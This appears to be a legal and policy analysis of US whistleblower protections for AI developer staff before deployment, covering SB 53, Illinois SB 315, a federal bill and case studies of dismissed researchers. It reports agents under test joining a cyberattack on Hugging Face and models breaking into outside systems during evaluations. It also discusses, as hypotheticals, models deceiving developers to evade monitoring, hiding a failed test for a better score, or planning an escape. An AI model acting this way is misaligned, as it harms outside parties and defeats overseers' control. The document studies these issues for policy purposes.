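When a developer becomes subject to SB 315 is slightly less clear than in California, because the Illinois definition leaves out the developer's intention. It covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. The natural reading still includes the first day of a training run, but a company could argue early in the run that its model has not yet reached 10^26 operations and might never do so.

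In Illinois, large frontier developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework, and yearly outside audits begin on the same date. The whistleblower section has no such delay, so companies that are already large need an anonymous internal channel from 1 January 2027. Throughout 2027, covered employees will be able to use that channel to report a danger in an unreleased model, but not a breach of the framework requirement, which will not yet apply.

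For most workers, the older Illinois Whistleblower Act matters more than SB 315 because it already protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger in good faith to a supervisor, a board member or a government agency. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and no computing threshold, and the danger does not have to come from a deployed model. It therefore covers an engineer in Chicago whose company trains models too small for SB 315, while an engineer doing the same job in San Francisco has no equivalent protection.

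SB 315 adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act that protects any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new law. The clause does not specify a recipient, so METR suggests that it may protect disclosures to the press or the public. No court has yet ruled on that reading, so an employee would be safer going to a state agency.

The new law gives individuals no right to sue over violations, and its civil penalties do not cover retaliation. A covered employee who is fired in retaliation would probably have to sue under the Whistleblower Act instead. Legislators also exempted employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 30 of the Act, and the reporting provisions are in section 20. They presumably meant section 20, but until they correct the mistake, someone who wants to see a report could argue that the exemption does not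 apply.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect far more people than SB 53 because it would cover current and former employees and contractors of any business engaged in commerce, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

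No part of the bill depends on deployment. It would protect three kinds of report:

- a violation of federal law connected with the "development, deployment, or use" of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could allow someone to steal AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

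The bill protects employees who disclose a danger only if they reasonably believe that someone has failed to respond to it appropriately. Sayidali and colleagues describe the protection without this condition. Suppose a tester discovers that an unreleased model can help with a biological weapon and tells her manager the same day. The company has had no time to respond, so a strict court might decide that she has not yet reported a failure. Her position is much stronger if the company does nothing for a month and she then goes to a federal agency. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

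An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. An employer could not use a contract to waive these rights or to force her into arbitration. The bill does not require companies to tell workers about these rights or to set up a reporting channel, so many workers might never learn that it protected them.

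The proposed federal law does not specify an effective date. A federal statute ordinarily takes effect when the president signs it, so protection would probably begin that day at every company, including those in the middle of a training run.

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

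In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block by objecting. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Federal proposals to override state law

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order directed federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws and to consider withholding some grants from states that have them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53's protections stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

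Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would override state laws on how companies build AI models, including rules on what a developer does before deployment. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general privacy, consumer-protection and civil rights laws would remain. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

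It is uncertain how that would affect the whistleblower provisions in SB 53 and SB 315. They concern risks that arise while a company builds a model, a stage the draft would stop states from regulating, but they are also employment law. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the stronger proposal.

General statutes such as section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would have a better chance of surviving, since they do not single out AI. They would still protect fewer reports, because employees would have fewer state duties whose breach they could report. New federal duties could make up for this, since section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the largest models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents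 and accept outside review. If it passed, section 1102.5 could protect a California employee who reported that a company had hidden an incident from the federal government. If Congress removed the state duties before the federal ones began, employees would have fewer violations to report in the meantime.

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that Congress could combine it with the rest of the package for a House vote in December. No part of the package had reached the House floor when he spoke.

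Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticised the leaked text. He says it would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents, which would undo most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. He does not discuss their whistleblower provisions. Even if those survived, section 1102.5 would no longer cover most of the AI-specific violations that staff with no safety role can now report under it. Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the part on state laws. Wiblin understands that the changes will cover standards for evaluators and requirements for kill switches, which would not restore the states' power to require incident reports.

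## The arguments for and against protection before deployment

California and Illinois have chosen to protect some staff from the first day of a large training run, and the federal bill would protect them at any stage. The case for starting so early has four premises:

1. Serious harm can occur before deployment.
2. At that stage, staff are often the only people who can see the danger.
3. A warning is worth more before a step that nobody can undo.
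4. Without protection, fewer staff will warn.

The first three arguments are about the value of early warnings. The fourth, about whether a law would produce more of them, has the weakest evidence.

### Harm before deployment

Until 2026 the first premise rested mainly on forecasts. In July 2025, for example, California State Assembly committee staff wrote of future models that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

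Two cases in the summer of 2026 gave some support to the argument for protection before deployment. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents (copies of a model that act on their own) under test had joined the attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured evaluations, which dated back to April. Anadolu Agency, reporting on the disclosure, said malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems.

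From what is publicly known, neither case came close to the harm that SB 53 treats as catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The cases show that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. The likelihood of a much worse accident at that stage remains a matter of judgement.

Some harm might begin inside the company and surface later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that companies use for their own research. If such a model pursued goals its developers did not intend, or if an intruder had tampered with it, it could distort safety research, insert flaws into code or corrupt the training data of later models. The damage would then reach customers through a different model, perhaps a year later.

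### Who can see the danger

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what a developer should disclose about its internal use of models, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They propose questions for companies to answer, including:

- how far the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones;
- how long the models work without a person steering them;
- what share of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews;
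- whether staff have tested if a model can fool the systems that monitor it.

An engineer on the right team already knows the answers to some of these questions. The paper acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can verify its report.

AI developers sometimes let outsiders examine their internal systems. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks. Outside experts can evidently find problems that staff have missed, but in both cases they had access only because the companies agreed to it.

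Victims can also notice harm before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. But the second premise is about the danger before harm occurs. If California's lawsuit is right that there were signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, those signs were inside OpenAI, where Hugging Face could not have seen them.

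### What an early warning is worth

A simple calculation helps to test the third premise. Investigating a concern pays if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

probability that the concern is right × share of the harm still preventable × size of the harm > cost of investigating

Suppose a danger would cause $1 billion in damage if real, and investigating it costs $5 million in staff time and a short delay. These figures, like the shares in the table, are invented. The last column gives the probability at which the investigation breaks even.

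| When the company hears of the concern | Share of harm still preventable | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 90% | 0.56%, or about 1 in 180 |
| After release on the company's own servers | 60% | 0.83%, or 1 in 120 |
| After the company publishes the model's weights | 5% | 10%, or 1 in 10 |

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Assembly committee staff noted that a developer cannot fully shut down a model whose weights are public, whereas it can withdraw one that runs only on its own servers.

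In this example, releasing the model on the company's servers raises the break-even probability by half, while publishing the weights multiplies it by 18. The irreversible step is therefore losing control of the weights, which may not coincide with deployment, since a thief could take them during training.

Early investigations can be worthwhile even if most concerns are false alarms. Investigating 100 concerns costs $500 million. If only one is right, investigating them all before release prevents $900 million of damage, while doing so after publication prevents $50 million.

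The result depends heavily on the cost of delay. If each investigation held up a launch and cost $50 million, the break-even probability before release would rise to 5.6%. After publication there is no launch to hold up, so an investigation might cost only $1 million, and the break-even probability would be 2%. The company would then need stronger grounds to investigate early than late, but the early investigation could still be worth more. If a concern had a 10% chance of being right, investigating it early would yield a net gain of $40 million, compared with $4 million for investigating it late.

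The break-even probability can also differ between the company and the public, because the company pays for the investigation while other people may bear most of the harm. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its break-even probability in the first row rises from 0.56% to 5.6%. A concern with a 2% chance of being right is then well worth investigating for the public but not worth the money to the company. A tester with such a concern has a reason to tell someone outside the company, even though that is against her employer's interests.

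### Whether staff stay silent without protection

The evidence that fear keeps AI staff quiet is mostly indirect. Staff have a lot to lose. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Many staff at American developers are also foreign citizens, who may lose their right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs.

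Some employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously, which also suggests fear, but they still raised their concerns. Fear may change how people raise a concern, and with whom, more often than it stops them from raising it.

Ganz and Koch describe the belief that nobody will act on a report as the main deterrent to whistleblowing. If they are right, a ban on retaliation will achieve little unless somebody competent reads the reports and answers them. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers says that almost all of them had tried an official channel before they approached the press. They were willing to report internally, whatever protection they had. But journalists seldom meet the people who said nothing, so this experience doesn't show how many there are.

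Advocates often cite a figure from fraud research. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud" in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They take the numbers from a 2018 law review article by S. Katyal. The numbers probably originate in a 2018 or earlier edition of a series of studies that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners began in 1996.

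The latest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits did, and that 55% of the tips came from employees. Employ​ees' tips therefore uncovered about 24% of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55).

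These numbers are much weaker evidence for legal protection than advocates suggest. The survey counts tips whether or not any law protected the person who gave them. It includes only detected frauds that examiners investigated, so it misses frauds that stayed hidden because staff were afraid to report them. In most of these cases the employer was also the victim and had good reason to welcome the tip. By contrast, a tester who warns about a model may be asking her employer to postpone a product. The typical fraud had run for 12 months before anyone detected it, so most tips concerned harm that was already under way.

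The survey suggests that insiders notice things that auditors miss, which is decent evidence for the second premise but almost none for the fourth. A better test would compare the number and quality of reports from AI staff in California before and after SB 53 took effect.

### What AI companies told California's legislators

The companies' letters about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, contain some of their clearest statements on whistleblowing. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety plans before training their largest models. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), it would also have let employees report to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner any model capable of causing critical harm. In June, soon after the "Right to Warn" letter, a committee recommended expanding the bill's whistleblower section, and legislators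 then did so.

In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company agreed that whistleblower protections "make sense" but considered the wording too broad. It warned of "spurious 'whistleblowing' that leaks IP or disrupts companies" over matters with little or no connection to catastrophic risk. It asked legislators to protect only reports that a company had made false statements about its safety plan or failed to comply with it. It also asked them to exclude contractors, who it said could include anyone from data labellers to food vendors.

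Those changes would have mattered most before deployment. With them, the bill would still have protected a tester who reported that her company had skipped a test its plan required, but not one who reported a danger the plan had failed to foresee. Such dangers are most likely to appear in a new model. Anthropic reasoned that the protections should match the areas where the state could act before harm occurred. But Anthropic's own list of those areas included "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", which its version of the whistleblower section omitted.

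Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company still called the whistleblower protections "overly expansive" and "subject to abuse", but gave no example of abuse. It thought the burden would probably be manageable if the state applied the law judiciously.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author on the same day. The company argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affect national security and competition with China. It did not mention whistleblowers. When The Markup asked about its treatment of whistleblowers, a spokesperson said company policy protected employees' rights to raise issues.

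According to The Information, AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might get out. Anthropic's July letter partly fits that description, although the company wanted to narrow the protections and keep the rest. OpenAI does not make the trade-secret argument in its letter, so if the company made that argument, it did so elsewhere.

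A year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the companies were much friendlier to SB 53. None of them openly opposed it, according to Transformer, and Anthropic endorsed it for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". SB 53 required less of them than SB 1047 would have, and its whistleblower protections narrowed as it moved through the legislature. The July 2025 version would have protected every employee of a large developer, as well as outside firms that assess catastrophic risk, while the enacted version covers only employees with safety responsibilities. Business groups had pressed for amendments, but it is unclear whether they asked for that one.

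### False alarms

Early concerns are often speculative. A tester may have one alarming result from a half-trained model, and her colleagues may spend a week on it before finding a fault in the test. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the Assembly analysis quotes, calls the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Precautions based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to prevent the harm.

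A company can protect staff from retaliation without stopping work whenever someone is worried. Managers can look at the test for an hour, conclude that it was faulty and carry on, as long as they don't punish the tester. Companies also make forecasts of this kind themselves and take them seriously, so a tester who predicts the same from the same data is not being frivolous. In its published description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025, Google stated that versions due within months might be able to give significant help with major cyberattacks.

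The objection is stronger if every concern leads to an expensive delay. On the figures above, 100 investigations at $50 million each would cost $5 billion, and if only one concern was right, they would prevent $900 million of damage. This is a good reason to do a quick first check of each report, but a weaker reason to let companies fire the people who make reports, because a company that punishes mistaken reports will probably deter some correct ones too.

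### Trade secrets and security

A whistleblower's report about an unreleased model may reveal more than a report about a product already on sale. Charnock and colleagues note that information about internal models could alert competitors to a new training run long before release, and might prompt them to speed up their own work. Details of a company's safeguards could help an attacker bypass them. Transformer reports that executives also worry about staff releasing trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

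The usual answer is to limit who may receive the report. SB 53, for example, does not cover reports to the press or the public. Ganz and Koch want much broader protections than California has, but they advise American legislators against covering public disclosure because doing so would be unprecedented in the United States. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar division for companies' own reports, with companies giving summaries to the public and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators over secure channels.

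This answers most of the objection, but government offices can leak or be hacked. An official who doesn't understand the technology may also not realise which part of a report is dangerous. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving such reports have technical experts available, mainly to judge the reports properly. Those experts could also help keep the reports secure.

### Whether existing law is enough

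In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic presented its narrower version as consistent with the protections already in California's Labor Code. But the code does not cover most dangers that involve no violation of the law. Transformer suggests that staff may have more protection than they realise, because some could present their concerns as reports of financial irregularities. That might work for a tester whose company has misled investors about safety. For most others, protection would depend on whether their lawyers could find a way to connect the concern to finances.

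The objection is stronger now. In 2025 the California State Assembly analysis could still cite a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy as an example of conduct that might not break any law. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, but those frameworks cover only the dangers that the developers thought of.

Broader wording may also leave gaps. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a law protecting reports of public health dangers might not clearly cover a risk such as an AI system's ability to persuade people.

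### The companies' own disclosures

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the public about their 2026 incidents, and OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. A defender of the companies could reasonably question whether a whistleblower would have added anything.

The timing weakens that defence. Hugging Face had already made the attack public when OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Anthropic made its disclosure after that attack was in the news, and about three months after the earliest evaluation it described. If Anthropic's staff noticed a problem in April, a protected report could have reached the authorities much sooner, but whistleblower protection would have made no difference if nobody noticed until July.

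The incidents also had victims outside the company, who might have found out anyway. A company has less reason to volunteer that an unreleased model can help someone make a toxin, because no one else is in a position to discover it. Although the disclosures suggest some candour about accidents that were likely to come out, they are poor evidence of what companies do about dangers that would otherwise stay secret.

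### Three possible starting points

Legislators who accept the case for early protection still have to choose when it begins. The table compares three options.

| Protection begins with | Main advantage | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The start of training | Covers every test of the model | Warnings during planning, such as a schedule that leaves too little time for tests |
| First internal use | Covers the period when the model starts to do real work | Warnings during planning and training, and in tests before the model's first use |
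| Deployment | Has a public and fairly clear date | All earlier warnings, and any danger from a model the company never releases |

First internal use is hard to date, although it seems a sensible compromise for when protection should begin. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely late in its development, according to Charnock and colleagues, so training and internal use overlapped. The company also set aside 24 hours to test a preview version for dangerous behaviour before making it widely available to staff. If protection began only then, a tester who found a serious problem during the 24 hours would have to report it without protection, at the time when a warning could do the most good. It is also unclear whether a cybersecurity evaluation counts as use, so someone who foresaw the Hugging Face attack might not have been protected under this rule.

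A law that protected staff only from deployment onward would not have covered that person, because the models were still experimental. How much else it would miss depends on how the company releases its models. If the company keeps a model on its own servers, a protected warning on the first day of sale can still prevent much of the harm. If it publishes the weights that day, protection begins just as a warning loses most of its value.

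Protection that starts with training, as in California, leaves out less than the other two starting points. It mainly leaves out planning, when the schedule and the choice of data are easiest to change. Legislators could cover planning too by protecting reports of a serious danger at any stage of a model's development, as the older Illinois Whistleblower Act does.

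## Which reports are protected before a law is broken or harm occurs

SB 53 protects a report of danger only if it describes a danger the Act recognises, comes from a covered employee, and goes to one of the few recipients the Act lists. A tester who correctly foresees a disaster and warns a newspaper has no claim under the Act if her employer fires her for it.

### Content

Section 1102.5 covers violations of law, however small the harm. New York's general whistleblower statute also covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), that includes significant harm to even a single person.

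SB 53 uses nearly the same words, but the danger must also result from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature built several conditions into that term:

- The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model must contribute materially to the harm.
- The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to property.
- All of the harm must arise from a single incident.
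- In that incident the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

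The table applies the two danger standards to hypothetical findings about an unreleased model. Section 1102.5 would cover none of these findings unless the company had also broken a law or regulation.

| Finding | New York | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent that could kill 200 people | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Criminals could direct the model to attack a hospital's computers, killing 200 patients | Probably covered | Not covered, because people direct the attack |
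| The model's bad medical advice could kill 200 patients in separate cases over a year | Probably covered | Not covered, because there is no single incident and the harm is not of a listed kind |
| The model could attack a hospital's computers unsupervised, killing 40 patients | Probably covered | Covered only if enough other people could be seriously injured |

The exclusion of human-directed attacks is large because much safety testing measures how far a model would help a human attacker. Outside the four kinds of weapon, SB 53 does not cover that danger, however great the harm.

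The $1 billion alternative may also fail to protect reports of purely financial risks. A risk of $2 billion in damage to banks' computer systems, with no injuries, meets the definition of catastrophic risk. But the employee must also have reason to believe there is a danger to public health or safety, and her employer could argue that a purely financial loss endangers neither.

### Critical safety incidents

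Employees could easily confuse a catastrophic risk with a critical safety incident, which is the event that a developer must report to the state. The term also determines who counts as a covered employee. For that purpose it means any of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death, injury or loss of property results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
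- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, deception of a developer is the only category of incident that can count before anyone has suffered harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains that late amendments limited some of the other categories to incidents that cause harm. The change was one of several meant to satisfy the bill's opponents.

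Deception should be treated differently because if a model hides its actions from the staff who monitor it, they may also fail to notice when it does something worse. But a model that conceals a failed software test to earn a better score would probably not qualify, because that alone does not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

LawAI criticises SB 53 because it protects employees who warn of a possible critical safety incident only if the danger is also catastrophic. For example, the Act may cover a security engineer because her job is to prevent the theft of model weights, but it would not protect her warning to her manager that thieves could take the weights and use them for $20 million of fraud.

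### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 also sets two standards for the employee's belief. To use the anonymous internal channel at a large frontier developer, she only needs to believe in good faith, meaning honestly, that the danger or violation exists. To be protected against retaliation, she needs reasonable cause for that belief, meaning that the facts she knows would lead a reasonable person in her position to believe the same thing. She can meet either standard even if she turns out to be wrong.

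Suppose a tester sees one transcript in which a half-trained model appears to plan an escape from the company's servers. She has not repeated the test, and a colleague has told her that the recording software often garbles transcripts. She is allowed to use the internal channel because she honestly believes the danger is real and catastrophic. If her manager works out who sent the report and fires her, a court may decide that one doubtful transcript did not give her reasonable cause. She would then have no claim under the Act's ban on retaliation, even though she used the channel as the Act intends.

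This gap matters most early in a model's development, when there is little evidence. The tester could repeat the test before reporting, but that takes time, and she may not have access to the model a week later. Legislators could close the gap by applying the good-faith standard to both. The expert group whose report preceded SB 53 pointed to "good faith" reporting of risks in cybersecurity as a possible model. But employers would then have to tolerate sincere reports based on almost no evidence. LawAI notes that reasonable cause is generally considered friendly to whistleblowers, so a tester with several consistent results should be able to meet the higher standard without difficulty.

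### Author

Covered employees are those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, but it is not yet clear who that includes. The definition could be read broadly to cover anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, or narrowly to cover only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI expects it to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but says that a court may have to decide.

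An engineer who builds data centres might therefore not learn whether she was a covered employee until she had reported a danger, lost her job and sued. If she is not covered, general law still protects her for reporting violations, including violations of SB 53.

A September 2025 amendment removed contractors from the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis noted that this would leave red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and outside auditors unprotected. A contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that she is an employee. LawAI also points out that SB 53, unlike the EU directive, does not protect a whistleblower's family. In the San Francisco area, couples often both work in AI, so a tester may fear for her husband's job as well as her own.

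#### Concerns raised as part of the job

Safety testers report dangers as part of their job, so their protection may depend on whether a routine test report counts as a disclosure. Section 1102.5 expressly protects employees whose duties include reporting, but SB 53 has no such provision. A company could argue that legislators deliberately left routine reports out of SB 53, since they had already protected them in section 1102.5.

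The better reading of SB 53 is that it protects reports even when employees make them as part of their job. The Act defines covered employees by their responsibility for risk, and it protects reports to their managers. If it excluded reports made as part of the job, it would exclude most of what covered employees tell their managers. The legislature also directed courts to interpret the Act liberally.

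Proving retaliation is harder when reporting is routine. If a tester has sent her manager 40 reports of possible dangers in a year and then loses her job, she has to connect the dismissal to one or more of them. Her case would be stronger if one report had changed how her manager treated her, or if she had written separately that she considered a particular danger catastrophic.

### Recipient

SB 53 protects a covered employee who makes her disclosure to:

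- the California Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The list leaves out the press, the public and outside safety organisations such as METR, even those the developer has hired to examine its models. It also leaves out colleagues who have no authority to act. The Act does not define "a federal authority". The term clearly includes a federal agency, but whether it includes a single member of Congress is less clear.

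The law may make the tester's job safer, but there may be nobody able to act on the danger she reports, even if she chooses a recipient on the list. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. After considering any risk to trade secrets or security, the Attorney General may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency.

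### Remedies

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. It might meet this demanding standard if a manager had recorded serious complaints about her work before she reported anything, but it will probably struggle if every complaint dates from after the report.

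A covered employee can also ask for a temporary court order, for example to get her job back before the trial. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. It must also consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees, meaning the risk that they will be too frightened to use their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it doesn't prevent the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. This may be the most useful remedy for a tester who reports before deployment, since the company could release the model long before a trial.

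An employee who wins may recover her lawyers' fees. Section 1102.5 sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for retaliation, and SB 53 did not raise it. That maximum is about one week's median pay for an Anthropic engineer, based on self-reported figures that Ganz and Koch cite. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, which is 100 times the maximum penalty for firing the employee who pointed out the failure. It is also uncertain whether the $10,000 penalty applies when the employee reported only a danger that broke no law, since section 1102.5 does not cover such reports.

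### A researcher who foresees 40 deaths

Suppose a covered employee in San Francisco believes that an unreleased model could attack a hospital's computers without supervision and kill 40 patients. She tells her manager, who fires her. She is covered and her manager is on the list of people who can receive protected reports, so her case depends on what she reported.

SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and on the natural reading it adds them together. An attack that killed 40 patients might well seriously injure 11 more, and the total of 51 victims would be enough to make the risk reportable. LawAI objects that even a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report, which is true if nobody else is hurt.

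The threshold also applies to the risk, and her best estimate is only one part of that. If she thinks the model has a 10% chance of carrying out such an attack, and that an attack would have a 20% chance of killing more than 50 people, the overall chance of more than 50 deaths is 2%. SB 53 does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material", so a lawyer could not assure her that 2% is enough.

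She should therefore report the likely injuries and the worst plausible outcome along with her best estimate. A less scrupulous colleague has a reason to exaggerate. In New York, neither would need to count victims so carefully, because 40 deaths would easily qualify as a substantial danger. The federal bill also has no minimum number of deaths.

A warning at OpenAI shows how much protection before harm occurs could matter. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October 2026. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models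 could ship on time.

If that account is accurate, the employees were right about a serious weakness. But the attack that followed seems to have fallen far short of SB 53's threshold, so the Act would have protected them only if they had reasonable cause to expect something far worse. Section 1102.5 might have protected them if they had reason to believe that the testing was unlawful, as California now alleges in its lawsuit. In a response quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

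### The executive dismissed in January 2026

Sayidali and colleagues describe the case of an OpenAI executive who was dismissed within weeks of objecting to a planned product and raising child-safety concerns. Her dismissal is established, but OpenAI's claim that she had discriminated against a colleague and any link between her objections and the dismissal remain allegations.

She raised her objections inside the company, so their recipients probably qualified under SB 53. As a senior safety executive, she may have been a covered employee, depending on whether her responsibilities included critical safety incidents. A claim under SB 53 would probably fail because of the content of her objections. A product can harm many children in separate conversations over several months without any one distinct incident, and most such harm would not fall under any of the listed kinds.

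She would have a better claim under section 1102.5 if she had told her managers that the company was already breaking a law on child safety or consumer protection. An objection to an unreleased product is less likely to disclose a violation, because the product may not break any law until people can use it. New York's standard would suit her better, since a serious danger to one child could be enough.

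If the content of her objections did qualify for protection, the short time between them and her dismissal would help her show that they contributed to it. OpenAI would then have to prove, to the higher standard, that it would have dismissed her for discrimination even if she had not objected. Under SB 53, the dispute would probably not reach that stage.

### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

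On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Journal's later, fuller account appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute followed a leak. On 1 September The Information published details of the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation. Its security team questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the records of the Hugging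 Face attack. About a week after the questioning, OpenAI fired all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The company told the Journal that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason it fired them. It also wrote in a public statement that its work requires "a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

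All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company fired him for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job".

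Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason for Wang's dismissal less clear.

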